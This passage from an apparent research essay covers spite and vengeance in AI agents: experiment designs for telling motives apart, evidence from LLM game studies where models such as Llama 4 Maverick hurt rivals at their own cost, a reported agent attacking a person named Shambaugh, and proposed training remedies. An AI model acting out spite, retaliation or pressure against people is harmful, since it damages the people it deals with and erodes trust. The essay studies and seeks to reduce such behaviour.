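The developer would run four versions of the game, and in each the model could take up to 50 points. In the first column of the table, the partner learns about the fine and then plays with other agents, so the fine could deter it. In the other columns, the partner never learns about the fine, and the software deletes the record.

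| Motive | Partner chose to keep everything, and is told | Partner chose to keep everything, not told | Computer made the choice, not told | Partner gave its share, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Punishes | – | – | – |
| Vengeance | Punishes | Punishes | – | – |
| Envy | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes | – |
| General spite | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes |

Crockett and colleagues group spite with inequity aversion because both depend only on payoffs. The last column shows a case where they differ. When both players have given, their payoffs are equal, so an inequity-averse agent leaves its partner alone, but a spiteful agent with a constant θ above one fifth still gives up some of its own payoff to reduce its partner's.

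Most agents will probably have mixed motives, so the amounts matter as well. Suppose an agent spends 9, 7, 3 and 2 points in the four versions, from left to right. If the motives simply add up, 2 points come from general spite, 1 from envy, 4 from vengeance and 2 from the chance to influence the partner.

An agent that follows a rigid rule, such as fining every partner that keeps everything, would look vengeful in this test. The developer could distinguish it from a vengeful agent by raising the maximum fine from 50 points to 150. An agent whose rule sets a fixed fine would spend the same as before, while one that values the partner's loss would probably spend more.

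The points also have to be worth something to the agent, which they may not have been for Liu and colleagues' models. A developer could let the agent spend its remaining points on extra attempts at a graded task. The agent should also have to answer questions about who will learn of the fine, as the people in Zurich did, because a model that overlooks this detail will punish equally in both conditions even if it isn't vengeful.

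Researchers sometimes use the last round of a game instead, since a fine in that round cannot improve later rounds. This may not work for language models. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the Qwen models did not contribute less in the last round, and even the largest one generally gave its usual amount when told that the round was final. If such a model punishes in the last round, it may do so only because it has not taken the end of the game into account.

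### Why asking about motives is not enough

People's explanations of why they punished were a poor guide to their motives in Crockett and colleagues' experiment, so asking an agent, though easier, may not reveal why it punished. On a five-point scale, punishers gave deterrence an average rating of 3.06 as a motive and retribution 1.75. The deterrence ratings correlated somewhat with behaviour (r = 0.42), but the retribution ratings were uncorrelated with how much people punished in secret (r = 0.02).

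Language models also give flattering accounts of other people's motives. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) had Gemma 4 12B rate the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague for fraudulent billing. They compared its ratings with readings of the same motives from its internal activity, on a scale where 1 matches texts that state a motive outright. When the doctor went to the authorities, the model rated duty at 1.26, but the internal reading was 0.66. For the wish to harm the colleague, the rating and the reading were both close to zero and did not clearly differ.

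In a similar story about an insurance employee, people cited a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of their explanations, depending on what the employee did. The model did so in at most 1% of its explanations, but in 55% to 93% when the story mentioned a grudge.

People may be too cynical about whistleblowers, so the gap does not prove the models wrong. Wu and Shi also did not ask a model about its own motives. But a developer who uses one model to review another's fines should expect it to miss spite unless the log contains an obvious grudge. Four recent Claude models gave similarly charitable ratings.

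### Signs of spite in current models

No published study seems to have run the hidden-punishment test on a language model. The closest evidence is from *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya et al., 2025), which had eight models choose how many points to give themselves and a rival model. The table shows one set of options. The last column gives the values of θ for which each option is best, calculated from the utility function above.

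| Option | Points for the chooser | Points for the rival | Best choice if θ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 0.75 |

Choosing B over A could be envy, because A leaves the chooser 2 points behind. Only C and D suggest something worse than envy, because B already puts the chooser ahead, and a chooser who picks C or D gives up points to push the rival further down.

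With this kind of menu, Llama 4 Maverick switched to options that heavily penalised the rival but also lowered its own score. In a different menu, where the gap between the two scores was meant to stay constant, a Qwen3 model cooperated at first, but after its rival made an aggressive choice, it gave up 4 points to lower the rival's score. Mistral Small cooperated throughout. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B and defended it on ethical grounds, although B also put them ahead.

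These results come from eight models that are now old, and they are weak evidence of spite. The prompts described the game as an evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead of its rival or behind. A model could reasonably conclude that its rank mattered and hurt the rival as a calculated way to win. The Qwen model's switch looks more like retaliation than general spite, but the researchers had supplied the rival's choice, and no version hid the response from the rival. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires about envy and got some hostile answers, but they acknowledge that a model may report emotions it does not have.

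The evidence from punishment games is no clearer. The models in Liu and colleagues' study punished unfair splits and accepted equal ones. This counts against general spite but fits vengeance, rigid rule-following or a wish to deter. Some Qwen 2.5 models fined the highest contributors before being fined themselves, which looks spiteful, but whom they fined changed with the wording of the prompt.

The motive in Shambaugh's case is also unclear, since the agent may have been trying to pressure him with the attack. It made no further attacks, so its behavior does not suggest a lasting wish to harm him. If the agent had secretly sabotaged his work with nothing to gain, that would have been much better evidence of vengeance.

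### Reducing spite while keeping deterrence

Macé and colleagues propose changing both how developers score agents and what they train them on. The simplest change is to score agents on their own results instead of on how they compare with others. In the earlier example, the agent with 30 tokens would then have no reason to spend one on hurting the leader. This seems the best of the proposals, because it removes the incentive itself and has little downside where a score is meaningful without comparing agents. It is harder to apply to a debate or an auction, where somebody has to win.

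Developers can also reward agents for benefiting others. If an agent has θ = 0.5 and the developer adds 0.2 times the other agent's payoff to its reward, the net θ is 0.3, just below the threshold for a fee of 1 and a fine of 3. With the Harvest beam, the developer would have to add at least 0.48. Raising the fee for harming others may therefore be as useful as making agents kinder.

Replacing some zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, would remove another source of spite. Macé and colleagues would do this only where other tasks teach the same skills, and they would exempt safety methods in which two AIs argue against each other. They would also drop games like Chicken, search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it there. They also suggest filtering out vengeful demonstrations and telling the people who provide demonstrations how to behave in conflicts.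 Filtering probably does less for language models, which have already been trained on a great deal of text about revenge before they are shown any demonstrations.

Agents should still be able to punish. Macé and colleagues want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour to deter it, not out of a desire for the offender to suffer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* similarly calls vengefulness a "crude instrument" for sustaining cooperation and prefers carefully calibrated punishment. But if an agent punishes only when it expects a benefit, its threat to punish is empty in a final encounter. One solution is for the agent to follow the policy it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, even when doing so no longer benefits it. Macé and colleagues think this may be difficult to train in practice.

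They are also unsure whether such remedies would last in an AI that ends up with goals its developers did not intend. Tendencies from early training might develop into those goals, in which case developers would have to remove spite early and predict what the tendencies will become. Or the final goals might depend mostly on what training rewards, and little on its early stages. Avoiding relative scores makes sense in both cases.

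### Is a less spiteful agent easier to exploit?

Spite can win an agent better terms. Suppose agents A and B dispute 10 hours of computing time. If they fight, each has an even chance of getting all of it but uses up 3 hours' worth of resources, so each can expect 5 − 3 = 2. A self-interested A accepts any offer above 2. If A is spiteful and subtracts half of B's payoff from its own (θ = 0.5), a fight is worth 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 to it, while an offer of 3 is worth only 3 − 0.5 × 7 = −0.5, so it refuses that offer and any other below 4.

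B would offer a self-interested A 3 hours. If B knows that A is spiteful, it offers 4, so A gains an hour. If B doesn't know, it offers 3 and they fight. A then gets an average of 2 hours instead of 3, and B gets 2 instead of 7. Spite therefore benefits A only if B knows about it more than half the time, and the pair loses 6 hours in every fight.

Macé and colleagues accept that rivals may offer worse deals to an agent they see as less spiteful, but expect the effect to be small, because rivals may not know what shapes the agent's preferences or may have already committed to a course of action. This reply is strong in the example, since if B's offer doesn't depend on A's spite, removing the spite raises A's share from 2 to 3.

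The reply is weaker for a widely available model. A rival can buy access to the same model, make it thousands of offers and find the lowest one it accepts. Developers also publish descriptions of how their models should behave. As agents become easier to study in advance, others will react more to their dispositions, and an agent that accepts anything above 2 will get more offers just above 2.

Macé and colleagues also argue that their remedies matter most when an AI has turned out to have the wrong goals, and that nobody needs to worry about such an AI getting a bad deal. That may be true of the catastrophic conflicts they have in mind, but it does not help a company whose well-behaved purchasing agent accepts poor terms today.

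The company can protect itself better, because A can get the same 4 hours without valuing B's loss. A's developer can give it a fixed rule to refuse anything below 4 hours and tell B about the rule in advance. Like a spiteful agent, A would sometimes have to fight to keep the rule believable. But once B offered 4 hours, A would have no reason to give up anything to make B worse off.
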